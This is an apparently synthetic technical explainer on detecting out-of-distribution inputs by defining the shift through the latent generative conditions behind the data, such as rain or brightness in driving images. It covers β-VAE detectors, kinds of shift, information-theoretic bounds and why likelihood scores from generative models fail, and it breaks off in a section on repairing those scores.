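# Out-of-distribution inputs defined through latent generative variables: detecting data from shifted operating conditions

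## Operating conditions, latent variables and out-of-distribution inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, inputs that arose under different conditions from its training data. These conditions include weather, lighting, the load on a machine and the position of a camera. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a driving experiment that shows the problem. They took DAVE-II, a neural network that NVIDIA designed to turn camera images into steering commands, and trained it on two scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. It steered accurately on images from those scenes. On a new scene with 60% precipitation, outside the training distribution, it steered wrongly and the car hit a roadside wall. The network's only output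 is a steering command, so it had no way to flag the unfamiliar scene. In the paper's later experiments the training data covered precipitation from 0 to 50%, so 60% is not an extreme value. Accurate steering also became erroneous when brightness jumped from 20% to 50% ten seconds into a drive.

DAVE-II is an old design, and newer networks perform better under changed conditions, though not uniformly. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained several driving networks on rural roads in summer, in daylight and dry weather, with cars as the only other traffic. They then changed one, two or three of those five conditions in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. A convolutional network, broadly similar to DAVE-II, fell from 100% success to about 41% after a single change. Networks that took their visual features from large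 pretrained image models stayed between 82% and 90% throughout. The most robust of these took more than two seconds per image, which is too slow for steering, while a lighter one took about 40 milliseconds. Across all the networks, moderate rain alone reduced success by about 7% on average, and nightfall by about 31%. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark with new scenarios and objects, still found widespread overfitting in seven recent driving models. All of this evidence comes from simulators.

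### Images and the factors behind them

Let x stand for one input, such as a camera image, and z for the list of conditions that produced it. In the scenes that Ramakrishna and colleagues generated, z has five entries: sun angle, cloudiness, precipitation, brightness and road segment. Each entry is a generative factor, a real condition that shapes the data. Papers also call it a "feature", "attribute" or "latent generative variable". "Latent" means that the variable does not appear directly in the data. An image file, for example, holds pixel values but no entry for rainfall. In a simulator, z literally produces x, because someone sets the values and the program renders the image from them. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, extend this assumption to images in general by treating the world as a simulator that turns factors into images.

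An image may contain thousands of numbers but be fully determined by a few. In the *3D Shapes Dataset* of Burgess and Kim (2018), each image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. A program drew every image from six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object shape and viewing angle. These factors take 10, 10, 10, 8, 4 and 15 values respectively, and the dataset contains each of the 480,000 combinations exactly once. The program can therefore reproduce any image from its six factor values.

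Photographs come with no such program. The usual argument for treating them similarly is the manifold hypothesis. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, state it as the assumption that high-dimensional data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. The dimension of that surface, the intrinsic dimension, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For natural images it is far below the number of pixels, according to research reviewed in *3L-D* (2026), a paper on a low-light image dataset. This supports the idea that a short description exists, but an estimate of the intrinsic dimension gives only the number of coordinates, not which one represents rain. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also found that even modest noise pushes the estimates upwards. In practice, engineers choose which variables to include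 in z for a real street, and they leave some out.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The training distribution is the probability distribution behind the training examples: which inputs occur, and how often. An input from that same distribution is in-distribution. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define the main departures from it by adding y, the correct answer for x. If the joint distribution P(x, y) is the same in training and in use, there is no shift. Otherwise, they distinguish two cases:

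- **Covariate shift.** P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The inputs look different while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Their example is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, shown to a classifier whose training pictures had dogs on grass.
- **Semantic shift.** P(y | x) changes, typically because a new kind of thing turns up. Their example is a fox, shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs.

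*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "semantic shift" only for new classes or concepts, whereas Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also count cases where people redefine an existing label. Hodge and colleagues give examples of covariate shift that are closer to the driving case, such as a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, or more rain or fog than the designers planned for. The CARLA crash fits this description because only the appearance of the road had changed. The road was straight, so the correct steering was the same in heavy rain as in light rain.

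Both definitions compare distributions of inputs and answers. The alternative is to compare the operating conditions themselves. An input then counts as OOD when the factors that generated it follow a different distribution from the factors behind the training data. "60% precipitation" then describes one entry of z, and we don't need to describe its effect on each pixel.

### What a detector is for

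A detector runs alongside the main network and gives each input a score that should be higher for OOD inputs. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In the system of Ramakrishna and colleagues, the alarm goes to a decision module, which switches the steering from DAVE-II to a second controller. In their tests they used CARLA's own autopilot as the second controller, which reads its information directly from the simulator. A real car has no equivalent, so they suggest giving it a controller that uses radar or lidar (laser ranging) instead of the camera.

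A detector should ideally also name the factor that caused the alarm, which is called attribution, because the choice of fallback depends on what has changed. Radar is a sensible substitute if rain has spoiled the camera image, but a less obvious remedy if the car has entered an unfamiliar kind of road. An operator who sees "precipitation" next to the alarm can also decide whether to wait, slow the vehicle down or collect more rainy training data. Hodge and colleagues list human intervention, a safe fallback and later updates to the data and model as possible responses. They also tie detection to the operational design domain, the specification of the conditions in which a system should work, because safety guarantees may not hold outside it.

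A detector makes a false alarm when it flags an in-distribution input and a missed detection when it fails to flag an OOD input. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms but fewer missed detections. Small error rates can matter a great deal on a stream of images. The simulated car in the CARLA experiments processed 13 images a second, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, acting on every image separately, would interrupt the driving about once every eight seconds on average.

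Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance across all possible thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. Suppose three in-distribution images score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD images score 3 and 5. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. An AUROC of 100% means perfect detection, and 50% is equivalent to random guessing (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026).

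The AUROC depends on which OOD inputs the researchers chose for the test. A detector may separate photographs from handwritten digits perfectly and still miss a moderate increase in rain. The AUROC also doesn't specify the detection threshold that a working system needs. For safety requirements, Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable targets, such as a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate.

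### The variational autoencoder

On a real road, the detector isn't given z. One option is to measure the conditions separately. Another is to train a network to compress each image into a few numbers, in the hope that those numbers vary with the conditions. Ramakrishna and colleagues' detector for the driving example takes the second approach, using a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013).

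A VAE consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder, that are trained together. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each of several latent dimensions, with a mean μ and a variance σ². Together these distributions make up a compressed code, c. (Papers usually write z for both the code and the factors, which makes the two easy to confuse.) The VAE then samples from each Gaussian by computing μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder takes the sampled code and tries to rebuild the image. Computing the sample as μ + σε lets the training procedure calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the reconstruction, and adjust the encoder accordingly.

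Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the images:

E[ln p(x | c)] − D_KL( q(c | x) ‖ p(c) )

Here q(c | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image x, and p(x | c) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given a code. The first term is high when the reconstruction is good. The second term is a penalty for how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior p(c), which Kingma and Welling fix as a standard normal in every dimension. They show that maximising the whole expression raises a lower bound on ln p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

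The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is the average of ln P(c) − ln Q(c) over samples c from P. It is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so the KL divergence is not a true distance (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026, *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*).

For one latent dimension, P is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and Q is the standard normal. The difference of the two log-densities is −½ ln σ² − (c − μ)²/(2σ²) + c²/2. Over samples from P, (c − μ)² averages σ² and c² averages μ² + σ². Substituting these gives

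D_KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

and the penalty for the whole code is the sum over its dimensions. With μ = 0 and σ = 1 the value is zero. Moving the mean to 2 raises it to 2. Leaving the mean at 0 but narrowing the Gaussian to σ = 0.1 gives about 1.8, and doing both gives about 3.8. The divergence thus grows when the encoder places an image far from the centre of the code, and also when it places the image very precisely. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image carries no information at all, as Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, note, since its samples are the same noise whatever the image shows.

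### What the weight β changes

Nothing in this objective refers to rain or brightness. A latent dimension is a coordinate that the network computes, whereas a generative factor is a condition in the world, and one factor may be spread across several dimensions or several factors mixed into one. Disentanglement is the property that each latent dimension responds to one generative factor and not to the others. To encourage it, Higgins and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a weight β:

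E[ln p(x | c)] − β · D_KL( q(c | x) ‖ p(c) )

A β-VAE with β = 1 is an ordinary VAE. Raising β above 1 increases the training penalty on information in the latent code, so the network learns to encode images using less of it. Burgess and colleagues tested this on images of a blurred spot on a black background that varied only in the spot's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

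A higher β makes reconstructions poorer, because less information passes through the code and fine detail is lost. β has no standard value. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities, and they say that the best setting depends on the dataset and the network.

A tight limit on information also affects which factors enter the code first. Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors of simple white shapes and had it reconstruct the images through a channel whose capacity they gradually increased. At 3.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the model reproduced only position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position came first because a shape a few pixels out of place matches the original poorly when compared pixel by pixel. The same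 would apply to road images, so the code could leave out a condition that changes few pixels even if it matters a great deal for steering.

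## Defining out-of-distribution data by the conditions that produced it

The definition rests on a two-step model of how data arise. First, a set of conditions z occurs with probability p(z). Those conditions then produce an input x with probability p(x | z). The second step is also a distribution because the same conditions can produce many images: raindrops fall in different places, and the camera adds noise. We can call p(x | z) the generator. Averaging over all the conditions gives the distribution of the inputs:

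p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Suppose 90% of the training images come from dry weather and 10% from rain. Then p(x) = 0.9 · p(x | dry) + 0.1 · p(x | rain). On a wetter route, the weights might both be 0.5, while rainy images look the same as before. In general, if z is the condition that produced x, new data are out-of-distribution when p_test(z) differs from p_train(z) and p(x | z) stays the same.

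Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, derive this from a model with two layers. Hidden factors z produce the image, and they also produce a set of recorded attributes a, such as colour and shape. One attribute is the label that a classifier has to predict. The image and the attributes depend on each other only through z, so their joint probability is p(z) p(a | z) p(x | z). Bayes' rule turns p(z) p(a | z) into p(a) p(z | a), and integrating over z leaves

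p(a, x) = p(a) ∫ p(x | z) p(z | a) dz

The integral is the probability of the image given its attributes. Wiles and colleagues assume that a shift replaces p(a) and leaves the integral unchanged. If the attributes record every factor exactly, a and z are the same and the formula reduces to p(z) p(x | z). If the attributes leave something out, p(z | a) must also stay fixed.

Later work uses the same idea under other names. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) defines "domain shift" as a change in the latent factors behind the inputs, such as the fonts in a set of scanned characters or the speakers in a set of recordings. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) assumes a hidden variable Z that influences both the input X and the correct answer, and lets P(Z)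 change while P(X | Z) stays the same.

### Three ways for the conditions to change

Wiles and colleagues study three shifts, which they illustrate with images of coloured shapes. Their test data always contain every combination of colour and shape equally often, and only the training data vary.

| Shift | Their name for it | Condition | Training data in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen-value | Unseen data shift | p_train(a = v) = 0 but p_test(a = v) > 0 | No red shapes |
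| Frequency | Low-data drift | p_train(a = v) is far below p_test(a = v) | Only a handful of red shapes |
| Combination | Spurious correlation | Two attributes are correlated in training but not in the test | Mostly blue ellipses and red hearts |

The two sets of names match closely but not exactly. A combination shift can also run the other way, when factors that were independent in training become correlated in use. Unseen data shift is the extreme case of low-data drift, in which the training probability falls to zero. For this shift, Wiles and colleagues also require the training data to contain at least two values of the attribute. A network trained on red and blue shapes can learn to ignore colour, which it could not learn from blue shapes alone.

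For two attributes a and b, these shifts are enough to build any other, because the joint distribution factors as p(a, b) = p(b | a) p(a). Unseen data shift and low-data drift change p(a), and spurious correlation changes p(b | a).

The best method depended on the kind of shift in their experiments, which compared 19 ways of making classifiers robust across more than 85,000 trained models. Under spurious correlation, the best method was to train a second network that edits an image to give it a different attribute value. Under low-data drift, pretraining on a large image collection did best. These experiments measured classification accuracy rather than detection, but they are a reason to be careful with claims of success on "OOD data" without a specified kind of shift.

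### Checking one factor at a time

Ramakrishna and colleagues divide the detection problem into deciding whether an image belongs to the training distribution and, if it does not, finding the factor f whose label lies outside P_f, the training distribution of that factor alone. This formulation works well for the crash in heavy rain, where one can identify both the problem and its cause from the precipitation reading alone.

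The second part assumes that some factor is unusual by itself, which need not be true. Suppose the training data contain only dry days and rainy nights, and the test data only rainy days and dry nights:

| | Dry day | Rainy day | Dry night | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Test | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In both datasets, half of the images show rain and half show night, so checking weather and time of day separately reveals nothing unusual. But the datasets share no combination of the two conditions. Every test image is therefore OOD, and the second part of the problem has no factor f to return.

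The chain rule for KL divergence splits the divergence between two joint distributions into the divergence for weather and the average divergence for time of day given the weather. Here the first term is zero and the second is infinite. The joint divergence becomes finite if each dataset has a few of the other's combinations. If the training data has 45% dry days, 45% rainy nights and 5% of each remaining combination, and the test data swaps the 45% and 5% figures, the joint divergence is 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. The divergence for each separate factor is still zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes, makes the same general point that two joint distributions can differ even when all their separate distributions agree.

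Checking every pair of factors would catch this example, and five factors have only ten pairs, but pairwise checks can miss a shift in combinations of three factors. Suppose the factors are rain, darkness and heavy traffic, each either present or absent. The training data contains only the cases where zero or two of them are present, in equal proportions, and the test data contains only the cases where one or three are, also in equal proportions. Every pair of factors then has the same distribution in both datasets, but no combination of all three appears in both.

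Engineers still have good reason to start with single factors. In the 3D Shapes dataset, counting the six factors separately takes 57 entries, while a full table of combinations takes 480,000. No realistic set of road recordings would fill a table that large. Single factors also make attribution simpler. After a combination shift, the correct attribution is a pair such as "rain in daylight", and a detector that can report only one factor has to output one that is familiar by itself.

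### How much of a shift reaches the image

A change in conditions can shrink on its way into the images, but it can't grow. To see why, let P stand for the test distributions and Q for the training distributions. The chain rule splits the divergence between the joint distributions of z and x in two ways:

D(P_zx ‖ Q_zx) = D(P_z ‖ Q_z) + D(P_x|z ‖ Q_x|z)

D(P_zx ‖ Q_zx) = D(P_x ‖ Q_x) + D(P_z|x ‖ Q_z|x)

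Each conditional term is an average over the test data. The last term in the first line is zero because the generator is the same in training and in the test. Equating the two lines, and assuming that the divergences are finite, gives

D(P_x ‖ Q_x) = D(P_z ‖ Q_z) − D(P_z|x ‖ Q_z|x)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the shift in x is at most as large as the shift in z. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds in the infinite case too. The subtracted term measures the part of the shift in z that cannot be detected from the images. It is positive when the probable conditions behind the same image differ between training and the test.

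The two shifts are equal if each image could have come from only one set of conditions. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption. It models the data as x = g(z), where g is an invertible function that all domains share, so x determines z. The shifts can also be equal when g is not invertible. The MIT notes give the example of a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, both symmetric around zero. Taking the absolute value of each draw discards its sign, but the divergence stays the same because both signs are equally likely under both distributions.

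At the other extreme, suppose wet and icy roads look identical to a camera. If the training data contain only wet roads and the test data only icy ones, the shift in z is infinite but the shift in x is zero, so no camera-based detector could detect the change in road condition.

#### A worked example with pixels

Let z be a single factor that follows a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean 0 in training and mean 3 in the test. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is 9/2 = 4.5 nats.

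The detector sees z only through n pixels, each equal to z plus its own noise, which also has variance 1:

x_i = z + ε_i

The average of the pixels carries all the information that they contain about z. The differences between pixels are pure noise and have the same distribution in both datasets. This average has variance 1 + 1/n, where the 1 comes from z and the 1/n from the averaged noise. Its mean is 0 in training and 3 in the test, so

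D(P_x ‖ Q_x) = 9 / (2(1 + 1/n)) = 4.5 · n/(n + 1)

One pixel gives 2.25 nats, half of the 4.5 nats between the two distributions of z. Ten pixels give 4.09 and a hundred give 4.46. The value approaches 4.5 as n grows but never reaches it, because extra pixels help the detector estimate z more precisely but can't move the two distributions of z further apart. If each pixel had a separate factor and all of those factors moved by 3, the total would be 2.25n nats and would grow without limit.

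Noise can also limit the fraction of a shift in z that appears in x. Suppose z is either "wet" or "dry" and x is a one-bit reading that is wrong 10% of the time. By a stronger form of the inequality in the MIT notes, the divergence between two distributions of x is at most (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 64% of the divergence between the corresponding distributions of z, whatever those distributions are.

The inequality also applies when a network compresses x into a code. A β-VAE's latent dimensions can't contain more evidence of a shift than the image does, although that evidence may be easier to use in a few numbers than in thousands of pixels.

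### Calling a single image out-of-distribution

The definition compares distributions, but a detector usually has to judge a single image. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) treats this problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the image x came from the training distribution P, and the alternative is that it came from another distribution Q in a set of candidates.

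They prove that no test can beat random guessing against every possible Q. A detector reduces each input x to a score, and many inputs share the same score, so some Q will differ from the training distribution but produce the same distribution of scores. Suppose the training data form a round Gaussian cloud and the score is the distance from its centre. Moving every point onto a single ray from the centre, at its original distance, makes the data look completely different but leaves every score unchanged.

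Any claim about OOD detection thus needs a stated set of alternatives. The factor-based definition supplies the set of all distributions of the form ∫ p(x | z) q(z) dz, where q(z) is some other distribution of conditions. This set excludes arbitrary rearrangements of the pixels, but a score can still fail to detect some shifts within it. A score based only on rainfall, for example, would not detect the swap of rainy nights for rainy days.

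The false-alarm rate is easier to control because it depends only on the training distribution. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses an invertible network to turn each input into numbers that should look like random noise, then tests whether they do. The method needs no OOD examples and strictly controls the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues' result still applies, so the method can't guarantee a high detection rate for every shift.

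Frequency shifts are particularly hard to detect from a single image. If rain rises from 10% of images in training to 50% in use, rainy images become five times as common, but each one is normal in both settings. A detector that flagged every rainy image would catch half of the new data but also falsely flag 10% of the training data.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, measure this by attaching a variable t to each example that records whether it belongs to the training or the test data. They define the shift as the mutual information between the example and t, which is the average number of bits of information that one example gives about which dataset it came from. If the two datasets in the rain example are equally large, knowing whether an image is rainy gives about 0.15 bits of the one bit needed to identify its dataset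 with certainty.

A larger sample makes the shift obvious. We would expect about 10 rainy images, give or take 3, among 100 independent images from the training conditions, and about 50 among 100 from the new conditions. However, 100 consecutive video frames all show the same weather, so they amount to little more than one observation of it.

#### Rare and impossible conditions

A condition may be missing from the training data because it was impossible in training or because it was rare. In the pixel example, about one training draw in 740 has z of 3 or higher, so a dataset of 500 images has roughly an even chance of containing none. Because such values are possible in training, the move from N(0, 1) to N(3, 1) is strictly a frequency shift, though an engineer who looked through 500 images without one might well call z = 3 an unseen value.

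Zhang and colleagues also prove that when the training and test distributions overlap, every test makes some errors. In this example, a detector that knew z exactly would reach an AUROC of 98.3%. With one noisy pixel, the best possible AUROC is 93.3%, and adding more pixels can't raise it above 98.3%.

In a simulator, the researcher can give a condition a training probability of exactly zero, as with 60% precipitation in the CARLA experiments. With road recordings, we know only that heavier rain did not occur while the camera was running. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between OOD detection and outlier detection, because an unusual input may come from a sparse part of the training distribution without any shift.

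The remedy also depends on whether a condition is rare or impossible in training. If it is rare, engineers can give its training examples more weight, in proportion to p_test(z)/p_train(z). In the rain example, each rainy image would count five times and each dry image about 0.56 times. If p_train(z) is zero, the ratio is undefined and there are no examples to weight. Prashant and colleagues correct their predictions with a similar ratio, so they require every test value of Z to have non-zero probability in training. Their method therefore covers frequency shifts but not unseen values.

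Conditions that never occur in training can still produce images that look like training images. Suppose z is always 0 in training and always 3 in the test. The divergence in z is infinite, but the divergence in one noisy pixel is only 4.5 nats, and some test images will resemble training images. In this case, adding pixels helps without limit, because n pixels give 4.5n nats.

### When the generator changes too

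All of this assumes that p(x | z) stays fixed, and a failing sensor breaks that assumption. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) sets out two terms from an older classification of dataset shifts. In "source component shift", the data come from several sources and the proportions change, which corresponds to a new p(z). In "domain shift", the training program receives only a modified version of the underlying data, x = f(x₀), and f changes between training and test. Often f is a measurement, so a sensor fault belongs in this second group. (The 2023 work on robustness "in the wild" uses "domain shift" for a change in the latent factors, so the term alone doesn't tell a reader which is meant.)

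Images alone may not be enough to distinguish a shift in z from a sensor fault. In the one-pixel example, if z keeps its training distribution but a sensor fault adds 3 to every reading, the pixel follows a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 2. It would follow the same distribution if the sensor were sound and z had moved to N(3, 1). The shift in x is 2.25 nats in both cases, but with the faulty sensor the shift in z is zero, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. A detector that attributed the alarm to z would then be wrong, and only a separate measurement of z could reveal the mistake. Other faults are easier to recognise. If one pixel is stuck at 20 while the other 99 average 3, no value of z plausibly explains the image.

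A factor that nobody listed has a similar effect. Let u be the amount of dirt on the lens, and suppose that z covers only weather and brightness. Then

p(x | z) = ∫ p(x | z, u) p(u | z) du

If the lens was clean throughout training and later gets dirty, p(u | z) changes, and p(x | z) changes as a result. The physics of light passing through a dirty lens, p(x | z, u), does not change. Adding u to the list of factors would make this an ordinary unseen-value shift again. Whether the generator is fixed therefore depends partly on how complete the list is, and nobody can list every factor for a real street.

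*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a medical case in which the department a patient visited influences the data but does not appear in the records. A pneumonia model learns the department's effect during training, so its predictions become unreliable in new departments or when equipment and protocols change. Listing the hospital or department as an attribute would help only partly. If a familiar hospital bought a new scanner, its images would change while the attribute kept its old value, so Wiles and colleagues' p(z | a) would not stay fixed.

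*Recovering Missing Degrees of Freedom in Simulation-Trained Field-Level Generative Models* (2026), a cosmology paper, tested both kinds of change on a generative model trained on simulations that contained only gravity. The model had an extra latent variable to absorb whatever the simulations left out. One test set came from simulations with fuller physics, including the behaviour of ordinary matter such as gas, which amounts to a new generator. Another changed the source redshift, which reflects how far away the observed light sources are and is closer to a changed condition. The extra variable moved in the negative direction for the new physics and in the positive direction for the new redshift, which separates these two cases. But the result also shows that a latent variable can respond to a change in the generator, so movement in one does not prove that a listed condition has changed.

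Training data cannot confirm the fixed-generator assumption for conditions it does not include. Images taken in dry weather, for example, contain no information about how rain will look. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) uses a fixed conditional generator to create artificial outlier images from points sampled outside the region that the training images occupy in a network's latent space. How realistic these images are depends on how well the generator works outside that region. The latent coordinates are also learned, so the sampled points need not correspond to any real condition.

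### New classes and distance from the training data

Much research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift, meaning new classes. The factor-based definition covers this case if "type of object" is one of the factors, because a new class is then an unseen value of that factor. But a definition based only on classes would not count a familiar road in unfamiliar rain as OOD, and it has no obvious meaning for a network like DAVE-II, which has no classes.

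Other methods measure an input's distance from the training data, usually using features that a classifier has learned. Li and colleagues argue that this distance does not measure whether the input came from a different distribution. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A standard distance score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that would separate them.

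They also found that the distance depends heavily on which features it uses. For networks trained on the large image collection ImageNet, keeping only the features most relevant to a given OOD dataset raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one dataset worked worse on others, and choosing them required access to the OOD data. A list of generative factors offers a way to choose features in advance, though the list may omit the factor that later changes.

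A distance measure can also miss a change in distribution when every feature is relevant. If a factor follows N(0, 1) in training but stays close to 0 in use, with a standard deviation of 0.1, every new input is near the centre of the training data. No distance threshold would flag these inputs, yet the KL divergence is about 1.8 nats, as in the earlier calculation for a narrowed Gaussian.

The factor-based definition also differs from covariate shift, because a change in p(z) can alter the correct answer for a given input. This happens if z affects the answer in ways that the input doesn't show, and Prashant and colleagues designed their method for this situation. In the example of wet and icy roads that look identical, suppose 1% of such images are of icy roads in training and 50% are in a colder region. The correct speed for the same image is then different, so P(y | x) has changed even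 though the generator is the same.

Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise "difference in distribution" as a definition because researchers who use it may think they have made progress on OOD data in general when their results hold only in limited cases. They instead distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Defining the shift through z answers part of this criticism, because researchers must then say which conditions changed and how. But any difference in p(z) still counts as a shift, even one that doesn't affect the system's performance.

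## Why the probability of the raw input is a poor test

A simpler approach to OOD detection ignores the conditions behind the image. Engineers fit a generative model to the training images, compute the density p(x) that the model gives each new image (papers usually call this the image's "likelihood"), and raise an alarm when it is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this method in 1994, and it needs no labels, list of factors or examples of OOD data.

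A normalizing flow suits this purpose because it computes the density exactly, whereas a VAE gives only a lower bound. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a code of the same size. Training pushes the codes of the training images towards a standard normal distribution, and the log-density of an image is

ln p(x) = ln p_code(f(x)) + ln |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. Its determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

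### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a flow called Glow. They trained it on one image collection and computed likelihoods for another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher likelihoods.

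| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both cases the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The same thing happened with a VAE and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all.

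Reversing the score would not help, because a Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 2026 with a newer kind of flow. Likelihood had an AUROC of 10.5% when they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and 98.0% when they swapped the datasets.

They also tested changed conditions using CIFAR-10-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. The AUROC was 100% for Gaussian noise but only 33% for fog, 26% for motion blur and 19% for altered contrast. An AUROC below 50% for fog means that foggy images usually had higher likelihoods than clear ones, so a low-density alarm would tend to miss them. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in EEG recordings. When the signals were resampled to imitate a changed recording, the likelihood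 was highest where the resampling was most severe.

### Why simple images score highly

Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that SVHN images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic curve around the shared average, which gives

E_SVHN[ln p(x)] − E_CIFAR[ln p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr( C (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR) )

Σ is the covariance matrix of each dataset and C is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p. In the simplified version of Glow that they analysed, the curvature of ln p is negative, so the data with the smaller variance get the higher average likelihood. SVHN has a smaller variance than CIFAR-10 and, in their words, "sits inside of" it. The analysis predicts that making images greyer, which shrinks their variance, will raise their likelihood, and they found that it did.

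Even a perfect model can assign higher density to shifted data than to its training data. In the earlier example, a factor follows N(0, 1) in training but has a standard deviation of only 0.1 in use. Under the model, data with mean 0 and variance s² have an average log-density of −½ ln(2π) − s²/2, so the new data score about 0.5 nats higher than the training data. With 3,072 such factors, the difference would be about 1,520 nats.

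Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the failure with a decomposition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. For training data P, new data Q and a fitted model M with density m,

E_P[ln m(x)] − E_Q[ln m(x)] = D(Q ‖ M) − D(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is the entropy, which is higher for more spread-out data. If the model fits perfectly, D(P ‖ M) is zero. In the one-factor example, D(Q ‖ M) is 1.8 nats and H(Q) − H(P) is −2.3 nats. The divergence indicates a clear shift, but the fall in entropy is larger.

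In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) challenge the variance explanation. They added so little noise to SVHN that its pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Glow then gave the noisy SVHN images lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10. This result fits the entropy explanation better, because even faint noise can add a lot of entropy to nearly flat areas of an image.

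Lu and colleagues also retrained Glow on a single complicated photograph. Its ranking of the CIFAR-10 test images still correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with the fully trained model's ranking, and simple images still came first. But PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, lost its original ranking after the same retraining. Lu and colleagues leave the cause open, but one photograph contains almost no information about the range of training conditions, so a ranking that survives such training can't mainly reflect those conditions.

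#### Attempts to repair the score

One proposed fix is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. The reasoning comes from high-dimensional normal distributions. The density of a standard normal distribution in d dimensions peaks at the centre, but when d is large, almost every draw lies about √d from it. A point near the centre is therefore atypical despite its high density.

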